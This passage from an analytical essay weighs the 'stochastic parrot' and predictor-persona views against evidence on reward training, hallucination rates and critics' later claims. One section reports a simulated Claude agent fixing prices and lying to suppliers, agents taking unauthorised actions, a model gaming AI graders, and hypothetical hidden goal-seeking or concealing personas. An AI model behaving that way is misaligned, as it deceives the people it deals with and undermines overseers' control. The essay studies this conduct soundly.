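Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model regularly succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some tasks that it already did well, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. This is good evidence that reward training can add ability, but it comes from a very small model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

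The question was still open in 2026, when Marks and colleagues called it very poorly understood. They also cite comparisons of models' internal features before and after post-training, one of which found that fewer than 1% were new. That fits the idea that post-training adds little, but a new skill could also consist of old features in a new combination. In METR's November results, models were not nearly as good at designing tests as at writing code. One would expect a smaller gap if reward training taught general competence, so the gains seem to stay fairly close to what a computer can check.

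For long tasks, the distinction between new ability and greater reliability matters less than it appears to. If a job has 50 steps and all of them have to succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about 0.5% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. The second agent can't do any single step that the first can't, but an observer would say that only the second can do the job.

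### What each exemption costs

A defender of the parrot view can say that the phrase described models trained only on text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* calls for retiring the phrase but agrees that it was coined for such models. *On Flocks*, a defense of the 2021 paper published by Cybernetic Forests, concedes that the phrase doesn't fit agents.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made no forecast about agents, so exempting models with post-training does little to weaken the paper. The exemption does seriously weaken the phrase as people later used it, because nearly every assistant since ChatGPT has had post-training. The phrase then describes only base models, which few people outside research use. Anyone who called a current chatbot a stochastic parrot to predict what it couldn't do was applying the phrase to an exempt system.

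The exemption also depends on how the dispute about ability is resolved. It is strongest if reward training supplies something that text could not, because the success of coding agents is then weak evidence about learning from text. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model had already learned most of the ability from text. A defender who says both that the phrase covered only text-trained models and that later training merely refines them can no longer use the exemption to dismiss the success of coding agents.

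janus's similar limit, to models trained on prediction, was explicit in 2022, before reward training had produced any of the results above, so it can't be an excuse made up afterwards. The essay also suggested that such a model might be only the foundation of a general AI, with something added on top, and that is a fair description of how developers went on to build coding agents. But janus thought the success of prediction had weakened the old expectation that reinforcement learning would be the way to general AI. Two years later reinforcement learning was back at the centre of the field, in combination with prediction.

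The 2022 essay by janus covers little of the training behind many of the largest gains since late 2024, so it deserves little credit for them. How much it deserves again depends on the dispute over whether reward training creates new abilities or only draws out existing ones, but in the opposite direction. The more that reward training only draws out abilities the model had already learned from prediction, the better the essay looks as a forecast.

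Neither exemption is unreasonable, but together they mean that surprisingly little in either early description applies to coding agents. The main attempt to extend either description is the 2026 account by Marks and colleagues.

### Whether a persona explains an agent that works for hours

Marks and colleagues ask whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant character. Their reason for doubt is that programs with random starting parameters have learned to play chess and Go better than any person by reinforcement learning alone. These programs pursued a goal very effectively without human examples, and so without any characters to draw on. Training a language model on rewards could in principle produce a similar pursuit of goals inside it, separate from the Assistant character.

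They describe a range of possibilities, some of which could be true together. The "shoggoth" in the table is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In cartoons about AI, it wears a friendly mask.

| Name of the view | What pursues goals | What one could miss by studying only the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only simulated characters; the network is like a neutral engine that runs them | Little |
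| Router | Characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | A drive that no single character has |
| Actor | Another character, who is playing the Assistant | That character's own aims |
| Narrative | Arguably the story in which the Assistant appears | Where the plot is heading |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, with aims that may be unlike any person's | Almost everything that matters |

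The router is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most relevant to agents. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever the user seems to lose interest. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted to keep users talking, even though none of its characters did. The mechanism would be crude, and its apparent goal would follow closely from whatever the developers had rewarded.

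Two of their experiments are evidence against the extreme views. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, as a base model might. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably have shown them there. In the other experiment, a user in the text tossed a coin to choose between requesting a simple probability calculation and requesting a program to help poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's line with "heads", the harmless outcome, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Post-training had evidently changed what the model predicts even when it isn't writing the Assistant's words, so it is no longer a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues say that the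 Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, in which case a looser form of the operating-system view would still be tenable.

Both experiments use a few lines of text, and neither involves an agent at work. For agents, the account rests on the more general argument that training can most easily reuse a character the model already has, and a programmer who reads an error message and tries something else is a familiar character. Marks and colleagues think this argument could weaken if developers train models for work that has no human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensors, which is still very different from software engineering.

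So far, both kinds of explanation can usually account for misbehaviour, although it ought to be more revealing. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers. A model imitating an unscrupulous manager would do the same, and so might one that had learned to maximise its score. Several companies also reported in 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression. Reward training would produce such behaviour if the grader's standards differed from the user's, but so could imitation of a familiar kind of person, such as a student who studies only for the exam.

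Marks and colleagues give an example in which the two explanations predict different activity inside the model. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a dishonest version of Alice, who knows the results and conceals them, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. The user gets the same answer either way. A researcher who could identify the relevant features might find the Olympic results active in the first case. In the second, the researcher might find them absent, and might also find a switching mechanism that belongs to neither character. In principle, researchers could use the same approach on an agent that games its tests, by looking for signs of a character who knows it is cheating.

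## Hallucination that persisted

A computer can test a coding agent's work automatically, but nobody has an equally easy way to check every sentence a chatbot writes about a person, a book or a court case. Language models still state some falsehoods as fact. These hallucinations fit the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" better than most of the results so far. But people who rejected that description also expected hallucinations, for different reasons, and their reasons lead to different predictions about when models will state falsehoods and what will reduce them.

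### What each view led people to expect

On the parrot view, a sentence with a false birthday is as good an output as one with the true date. The weak version of the forecast, that models of any size would still produce some fluent falsehoods, was fairly safe given how often GPT-3 contradicted itself. The strong version was that neither scale nor later training would reduce these falsehoods.

Someone who holds the predictor-persona view would expect the same falsehoods, because a predictor aims at realistic text, as janus put it, and the Assistant is a character whose job is to answer. People seldom publish the fact that they don't know something, so written text contains many confident answers and few admissions of ignorance. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that training text rarely breaks off with "actually never mind, I have no idea". But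 someone who holds the predictor-persona view would also expect fewer falsehoods if training produces a character who admits ignorance.

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Shanahan and colleagues had expected invented answers to vary like this. Three attempts are weak evidence, but other researchers have detected hallucinations by checking for inconsistent answers.

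### Facts that appear once in the training data

Suppose a training set contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't give that person's birthday. So the chance that the next statement from the same sources will concern somebody new is also about 20%. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

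A model that matches such text will give about 20% of its probability to statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has to guess those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved a result of this kind for text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to training data that sometimes contain "I don't know" as the answer. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate satisfies

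$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model and the training distribution in the total probability of all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*.

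For birthdays *E* is 364. With 100 million examples, 20% of facts seen once and perfect calibration, the bound is

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - 0 \approx 0.18$$

So at least 18% of the answers will be false. With more examples and the same share of facts seen once, this lower bound rises towards 19.5%, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20%. They also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so a much higher rate would need another cause.

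The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask about a subject as often as the text mentions it. Real conditions are worse and would probably raise the error rate. A more restrictive assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the text gives a clue to them. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but arithmetic doesn't because a model can learn the rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or in references to books and articles, since a real publication usually appears in several places.

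The bound is also weak unless δ is small. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave its likelier answers too much or too little probability overall could reduce its training penalty by rescaling those probabilities. But a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and if the training text always supplies a date, that model's δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and declined everything else would be more useful, and it would never hallucinate either. The theorem therefore applies to systems that imitate their training text, and developers can train a model to do something else.

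Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with actual models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The size of the effect varied too much between models and data sets for them to treat the bound as an equation, so they focused on the effect's direction. The 20% is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

The proof covers any learning algorithm, whether or not the model understands what a birthday is. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a statement counts as a fact simply because it belongs to the range of documents that the training data come from. A person who had read the same text and understood all of it wouldn't know the missing birthdays either, which is a problem for anyone who attributes these errors to the lack of a connection between words and things. But the person could say that they don't know, so the model's failure to say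 so needs its own explanation.

Some errors are not caused by facts missing from the training data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counts correctly because it spells the word out first.

### Why further training leaves models guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while declining to answer guarantees zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score that response below an answer containing some falsehoods. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will favour the versions that guess.

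Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

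Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in Nature in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper is convincing that accuracy tests create an incentive to hallucinate, but it is less clear how much of any model's hallucination they cause. The same incentive can also arise in a company's own training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in its usual form, gives a model no more credit for admitting it doesn't know than for answering wrongly. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which could change its own training without waiting for others to change their tests.

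### Measured rates

OpenAI has tested several models on two sets of short factual questions. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has about 4,000 questions, each with a single indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues collected these questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses, so they are harder than what most people ask and the error rates are high.

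OpenAI (2025) reported these results in its system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, with the earlier o1 for comparison:

| Model | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its smaller size. It said o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, but that the cause needed more research. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 left 37% of PersonQA unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. A model that guessed more often would produce this pattern even if it knew no less than before.

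Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined the test's questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which don't reason before they answer. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model detect that it lacks the answer.

The trend on SimpleQA then reversed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5:

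| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The newer model achieved this improvement by leaving half the test unanswered. More than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so it still answered many questions it should have declined.

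*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a test that compares models' descriptions of people, places and other subjects with known facts. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, a gap almost entirely due to Llama declining far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which the paper describes as too many for a useful assistant.

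Models from different developers refuse requests at very different rates. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that models invent, gave coding requests to five models in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.3% of the time.

More capable models don't reliably hallucinate less. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that some models with strong general scores had high hallucination rates, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did well. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answered 86% of the remaining 43% of questions wrongly, or about 37% of the whole test. The site misreads the rate when it concludes that the model produces about 1.5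 false answers for each correct one. The same page gives Claude Opus 4.7 a rate of 36% with roughly the same accuracy, which would mean wrong answers to about 15% of the questions. These figures are second-hand, but the gap between the two models is too large for a small error to explain.

Letting a model search helps, but how much depends on the task. OpenAI says some models get nearly everything right on SimpleQA, presumably by looking up the answers. On harder tasks such as legal research, products that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those products are older than the models above and the test was different, so the figures can't establish whether search would have helped GPT-5.5. Kalai and colleagues add that if only right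 answers earn points, the scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

### Signs that models represent what they know

A model can decline the questions it would get wrong only if something inside it distinguishes them from the ones it would get right. Early evidence of such a distinction was weak. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers matched how often the answers were right. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no", although further training and other adjustments improved the match.

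Two years later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models, by contrast, were well calibrated on varied multiple-choice questions. They also had models judge whether their own proposed answers were true, and trained models to estimate in advance whether they would know an answer. These estimates reflected relevant source material in the prompt. Calibration got worse when one of the options was "none of the above".

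Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, so one would expect a good predictor to be well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pre-training and much less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had found that they could correct similar miscalibration in their own model by adjusting the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks tokens. So at least in that model, the later training had distorted the information about uncertainty without destroying it.

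Researchers have also found part of the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified directions in a model's internal state that indicate whether it recognises the name of, say, an athlete or a film. The researchers found these directions in a base model, yet changing them affected whether the chat version refused to answer. The signal for an unfamiliar name also seemed to disrupt the parts of the network that normally carry facts about the name to where the answer begins.

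In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues described a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers switched on these familiar-name features for an unfamiliar name, the model made up facts about the person. Some ordinary hallucinations may therefore arise when a name is familiar enough to turn off the refusal but the model can't recall the fact the user wants.

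On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions and wrong on 26%. If it had given o4-mini's answers but withheld about half of them at random, it would have been right on about 12% and wrong on about 36%. The two models may differ in which questions they can answer correctly, but gpt-5-thinking-mini evidently withheld mainly answers that would have been wrong.

These findings favour the predictor-persona view, which would lead one to expect a base model to represent its own uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that post-training reused an existing signal when it taught the Assistant to decline. The circuits are weaker evidence about characters, since a mechanism that detects familiar names could exist without any persona. A defender of the parrot view can fairly say that recognising a name means only that the name was common in the training text. The signal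 still helps to separate true answers from false ones, though, and people who took the parrot phrase to mean that nothing in the model could do this were wrong.

### Invented cases in court

On 22 June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined lawyers $5,000 who had cited decisions made up by ChatGPT, believing they were real. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who teaches law, has since kept *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about such material.

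The list contained 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By late December it had an estimated 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* recorded a total of 1,545 on 4 June 2026. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, gives 2,184 for 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

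The list grew by just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in 2026, and the rate did not rise further over the summer. This growth can't show whether models became more or less truthful, because more lawyers and litigants were using chatbots, judges were learning what to look for, and nobody knows how many filings relied on a chatbot without containing a false citation. The list also leaves out fabrications that no court noticed.

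The theorem about facts seen once doesn't obviously explain these cases. A published decision that later courts rely on will appear many times in the training text, like the articles for which Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical need to hallucinate. The form of the request is a more likely cause. A lawyer may ask for a precedent that supports a particular argument when none exists, and a made-up decision is a more realistic continuation of a legal brief than an admission that the argument has no support.

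### Whether persistence vindicates the parrot view

The weak version of the parrot forecast was right that hallucination would persist, but the strong version was wrong that training wouldn't change the rate. Errors on SimpleQA fell from 75% to 26% between two small OpenAI models, and most of the reduction came from training a model to decline to answer. The rise in errors on PersonQA a few months earlier doesn't support the strong version, because it also suggests that the rate depends on how developers train a model.

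The success of the weak forecast, that models would still hallucinate, barely favours the parrot view over the predictor-persona view, whose holders also expected falsehoods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2021 the parrot side was certain hallucination would still occur in 2026 and the other side thought it 95% likely. Its occurrence would then favour the parrot view by a factor of about 1.05. Kalai and Vempala write that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. If they are right, a model's falsehoods can't show that it lacks understanding.

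Since gpt-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, it had no more knowledge than that model. A defender of the parrot view could add that a model may still be a stochastic parrot after being trained to decline questions. But the evidence for the parrot view would have been much stronger if training had been unable to teach a model when to decline, or if researchers had looked for an internal sign that a model lacks an answer and found none.

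The court cases support a different part of the 2021 paper, its warning that readers would mistake fluent text for the words of someone accountable for them. People have now signed many hundreds of court filings after making that mistake.

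## Whether proponents revised their claims or moved the goalposts

Suppose a critic said in 1990 that no computer would beat the world chess champion, and one did in 1997. She could revise her claim by admitting she was wrong, or narrow it by saying she meant games without a clock. She could deny that it was a forecast and say she was only describing how chess programs worked. Or she could say that computers still couldn't beat the best Go players, and that she had meant this by skill all along.

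Proponents move the goalposts only when they replace a failed test with a harder one and present the claim as unchanged. Narrowing a claim is fair if the original statement included the limit, and denying that it was a forecast is fair if it didn't rule anything out. Telling these responses apart requires dated statements by the same person. If one sceptic doubted in 2020 that models could add and a different sceptic asked for original theorems in 2025, that doesn't show that either moved the goalposts.

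### What Bender says the phrase means

In May 2026, Bender published a list of "frequently unasked questions" about stochastic parrots on her Medium blog. She wrote that the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and that it describes language models, not "AI". She also allowed that a model trained on both images and text might meet her definition of understanding, though only thinly.

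Well before that, in an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she had said the phrase was "just a description" of a language model, though an insulting thing to say about a person. The 2021 sentence supports her, since it describes what a language model is and doesn't mention any task. If the phrase is a description, it isn't a forecast, but evidence can still count against it. An engineer can check with a magnet whether a bridge is made of steel, even though that description doesn't predict how much the bridge will carry. The 2021 paper also included the claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which affects the moves it writes, is evidence against that as a general claim about systems trained to predict sequences.

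The scope of the description has also varied. In the same interview, Bender said that people who hear the phrase as an insult take it to mean that a model has no inner life, "which is true. That's what we mean by the phrase." In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview from November, she said that people imagine a mind behind the text and that in this case the mind does not exist. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) had already denied that a model has communicative intent, so her claim isn't new. But this part of the original claim is the hardest to test, because researchers can look inside a network for a representation of a game board but have no agreed way to look for an inner life.

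The idea was limited to language models from the start, because the 2021 definition begins by saying what "an LM" is. Bender has since used it more broadly. A notice from UCLA Library (2023) for one of her talks described ChatGPT and all other language models as "nothing more than ungrounded text synthesis machines". ChatGPT had been through extensive post-training by then. In the 2024 interview she called Google's AI Overview, which combines a language model with a search engine, "a stochastic parrot thing". *The AI Con*, the 2025 book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes language models as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". "Autocomplete" fairly describes how a model produces text, one token at a time, but "nothing more" is a much stronger claim and is hard to square with a model that chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. The limit to language models is therefore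 a good defence of the paper, but not of everything Bender has said since.

Bender's remark about images is the closest of the three to a revision, but it follows from the premise of the 2020 argument, which concerned systems trained only on form. A system that also receives pictures can link the word "coconut" to something that isn't a word. In the 2024 interview, she mentioned "whatever mapping between text and image is truly in the model" and warned that people would believe it was more than it is. She deserves credit for stating the concession openly. It may also matter more than the word "thinly" suggests, because the most capable models are no longer trained on text alone. The strict claim of no understanding would therefore no longer apply to many of the systems that people argue about.

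Her reply that a stochastic system remixes its training data also predates the mathematical proofs of 2026 that it is now used against, so she can't have devised it to deal with them. When an interviewer suggested in 2024 that the parrot was constantly producing something new, she answered that this is what "stochastic" means.

### Claims in her interviews that can be graded

Although Bender denies that "stochastic parrot" is a hypothesis, she has made other claims that can be tested against evidence. In October 2024 she objected to the word "hallucination", partly because it implies that a model is mostly right. She said a model is always predicting a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance".

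On an ordinary reading this is wrong, and there was good evidence against it at the time. GPT-4's scores on school arithmetic in 2023 were far too high to be chance, and larger models could estimate fairly well which of their own answers were correct. A more charitable reading, that nothing in next-token training aims at truth, is correct about pre-training, but by 2024 developers were also rewarding models for accurate answers. In a November 2026 interview with El Español, she said more mildly that a model doesn't always give you real or useful information. This is much easier to defend, but a passing remark is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

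In the other example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told students at Stanford that they could ask a language model to clone TikTok, capture its users, steal its music and write the program in 30 seconds. Bender replied that this showed "complete ignorance about how large language models work", and that "you can't instruct it to do that for you."

She was right about the request as a whole, because no program can take another company's users just by existing, and she pointed out that the value of a social network lies in its people. Her claim about writing the program has held up less well. Coding agents have since worked on much larger jobs than a simple video-sharing app, though not in 30 seconds. Their success doesn't refute her statement, which was about the systems of 2024. But she attributed Schmidt's mistake to his ignorance of how the models work, so she was using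 a description of how they work to conclude what they couldn't do. People who treat the parrot phrase as a guide to capabilities make the same kind of inference.

Proponents came closest to moving the goalposts in what they wrote about test performance. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which would have led readers to think that test results mattered. But in January 2026, Bender and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that a system isn't intelligent even if it performs perfectly at the kinds of task that people link with intelligence.

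These two statements don't prove the charge. The earlier one is about understanding language and the later one is about the word "intelligent", each has a different co-author, and the 2020 paper had already suggested that good translation might not require understanding. The later statement also doesn't set a harder test. It is more accurate to say that Bender has stopped treating tests as relevant, which means a model's failures can't support her present position any more than its successes can undermine it. However, Bender and Inie also write that describing these systems in human terms oversells something "likely to under-deliver". That claim is about performance, so flawless performance would count against it.

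Some of Bender's retractions are explicit, including her 2024 list of developments that she and her co-authors had failed to foresee. That list is mainly about people and companies, and so is her recent work. The outline of her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, lists six ways in which AI development dehumanises people, such as its hidden labour, and none of them depends on what models can't do. The 2020 claim that no pure language model could add three and five most needs a plain revision, and no later account of what the parrot phrase means can make it correct.

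### The co-authors and a defender who stepped back

In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell published a Medium post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", in which she wrote that the phrase applies to language models but not to the AI systems that developers build around them. She wrote that a model learns which pieces of text tend to follow which others, and that it parrots short spans that are probable in the context rather than playing back its training text word for word.

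Mitchell announced this narrowing in her title, and the history makes it more reasonable than it may look. Bender recalled in the 2024 interview that she and her co-authors felt "kind of on thin ice" when they wrote the parrot passage, because in late 2020 people mostly used language models as parts of larger systems. In speech recognition, for example, one component turns the sound into several possible sentences and the language model ranks them by how likely they are. The information about what somebody said comes from the recording. One could describe a coding agent in the same way, since the test results and error messages come from outside the model. The comparison is limited, though, because the model in a coding agent writes the program rather than choosing between candidates that another component produced.

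Mitchell also wrote that the framing was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. David Manheim, who wrote *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, doubts that the phrase was originally used to make this argument. The text supports Mitchell here, because the sentence that introduces the phrase begins "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output", and the surrounding passage is about why readers find meaning in the output. But the rest of that sentence is a claim about what the system is. That claim needs its own evidence, because a warning against inferring intelligence from fluency doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence.

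Timnit Gebru's later argument has been about which systems people should build. In a 2024 article, she and Émile Torres opposed trying to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. A coding agent's success doesn't count against that position, and someone worried about powerful general systems might even cite it in support. In 2025, Mitchell and others similarly argued against developing fully autonomous agents because of the risks.

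Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, didn't co-write the 2021 paper but has defended it for years. In 2026 he said he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agents. He had been calling them "stochastic flocks", because several models pass text to each other, but he had doubts about that phrase too. His reasons had little to do with test results. At a conference of agent designers, he found that many stopped listening when they heard the word "parrot". Mitchell's post had also made him hesitate, and he worried that defending Bender's work in his own words might misrepresent her.

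Bender thought hostility to the phrase was partly misogyny, and Salvaggio agreed. She also asked him what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors had denied. He answered that they can generate text, code and images, and that the output is sometimes what people asked for. Neither of them named a task that the 2021 paper had said was impossible. This fits Salvaggio's main argument that serious criticism never depended on the systems being useless. Serious critics' concerns include unreliable software, unclear responsibility for mistakes, and waste, all of which can get worse as more people find agents useful. He concedes that a lot of "lazy critique" did assume the systems were useless, so people who attack that position aren't inventing it.

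In October, Salvaggio went through the definition of a stochastic parrot line by line. His own version, in *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026), is "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability", which he says may be narrower than the original. It leaves out the claim about a model of the world. He had most trouble with the claim that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use people's ratings of answers to adjust their models' text to suit an imagined reader.

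The paper's reason for these claims is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio also raises the objection that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He replies that the data preserve the form of these exchanges without the intent behind them, and he compares the model to a dog that can go to church but can't be Catholic. A model could lack this intent and still predict a reader's reactions very well, so his reply gives no reason to expect poor performance.

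### Marcus and dated predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who tested GPT-3's common sense in 2020, publishes dated predictions and returns to them, which most participants in this dispute have avoided doing. He has said that the parrot phrase "vividly captures something real", but his explanation differs from Bender's. He thinks that reasoning needs explicit symbols and variables and that neural networks lack them. His successful predictions therefore support caution about language models in general, and only indirectly support the argument about form and meaning.

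In March 2024 Marcus made seven predictions for that year. They included that there would be no massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one), that seven to ten models would reach GPT-4's level, that companies would fight a price war, and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucination. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with "a possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

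| Made | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The trouble with physics in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, won't go away | By Marcus's own account it hadn't by the start of 2025 |
| March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024 | No GPT-5 that year, but o1 and the o3 preview began the shift to reasoning models |
| March 2024 | No robust solution to hallucination in 2024 | Correct, and models still hallucinated in 2026 |
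| Start of 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Correct on demanding definitions, disputed on looser ones |

Marcus's verdict on hallucination is sound, but his verdict on the massive advance is too generous. He was right that no company released anything called GPT-5, but he had also predicted that there would be no massive advance, and the o3 preview did far better on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that December than GPT-4o had done earlier in the year. His asterisk partly revises the claim, but the o3 result called for a larger revision.

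A critic whom Marcus had asked to check the list suggested reversing each prediction and asking which version fits better. This test shows how much a prediction excludes. "Somebody will find a robust solution to hallucination" clearly fits worse than what Marcus wrote. "There will be a massive advance" is a much closer call, and readers who tried the exercise disagreed about it.

Marcus also graded seven predictions he had made about GPT-4 in December 2022, before its release. He reported that they had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. The predictions needed to hold only for GPT-4, so he was applying a stricter test than the original, whereas his critics usually accuse sceptics of loosening their tests.

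When Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI in 2025, he added that people would "play games to weaken the definition". Because he raised this concern in advance, no one can accuse him of inventing it later. But it also lets him dismiss any claim that AGI has arrived as a game with the definition. The forecast would have been better if it had named the tasks a system must perform to count as AGI.

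His bet with Miles Brundage does name them. Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, expects much faster progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and appoint a panel of judges. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If *p* is the probability that the systems succeed, the two sides of the bet are equal when

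$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{20{,}000}{22{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

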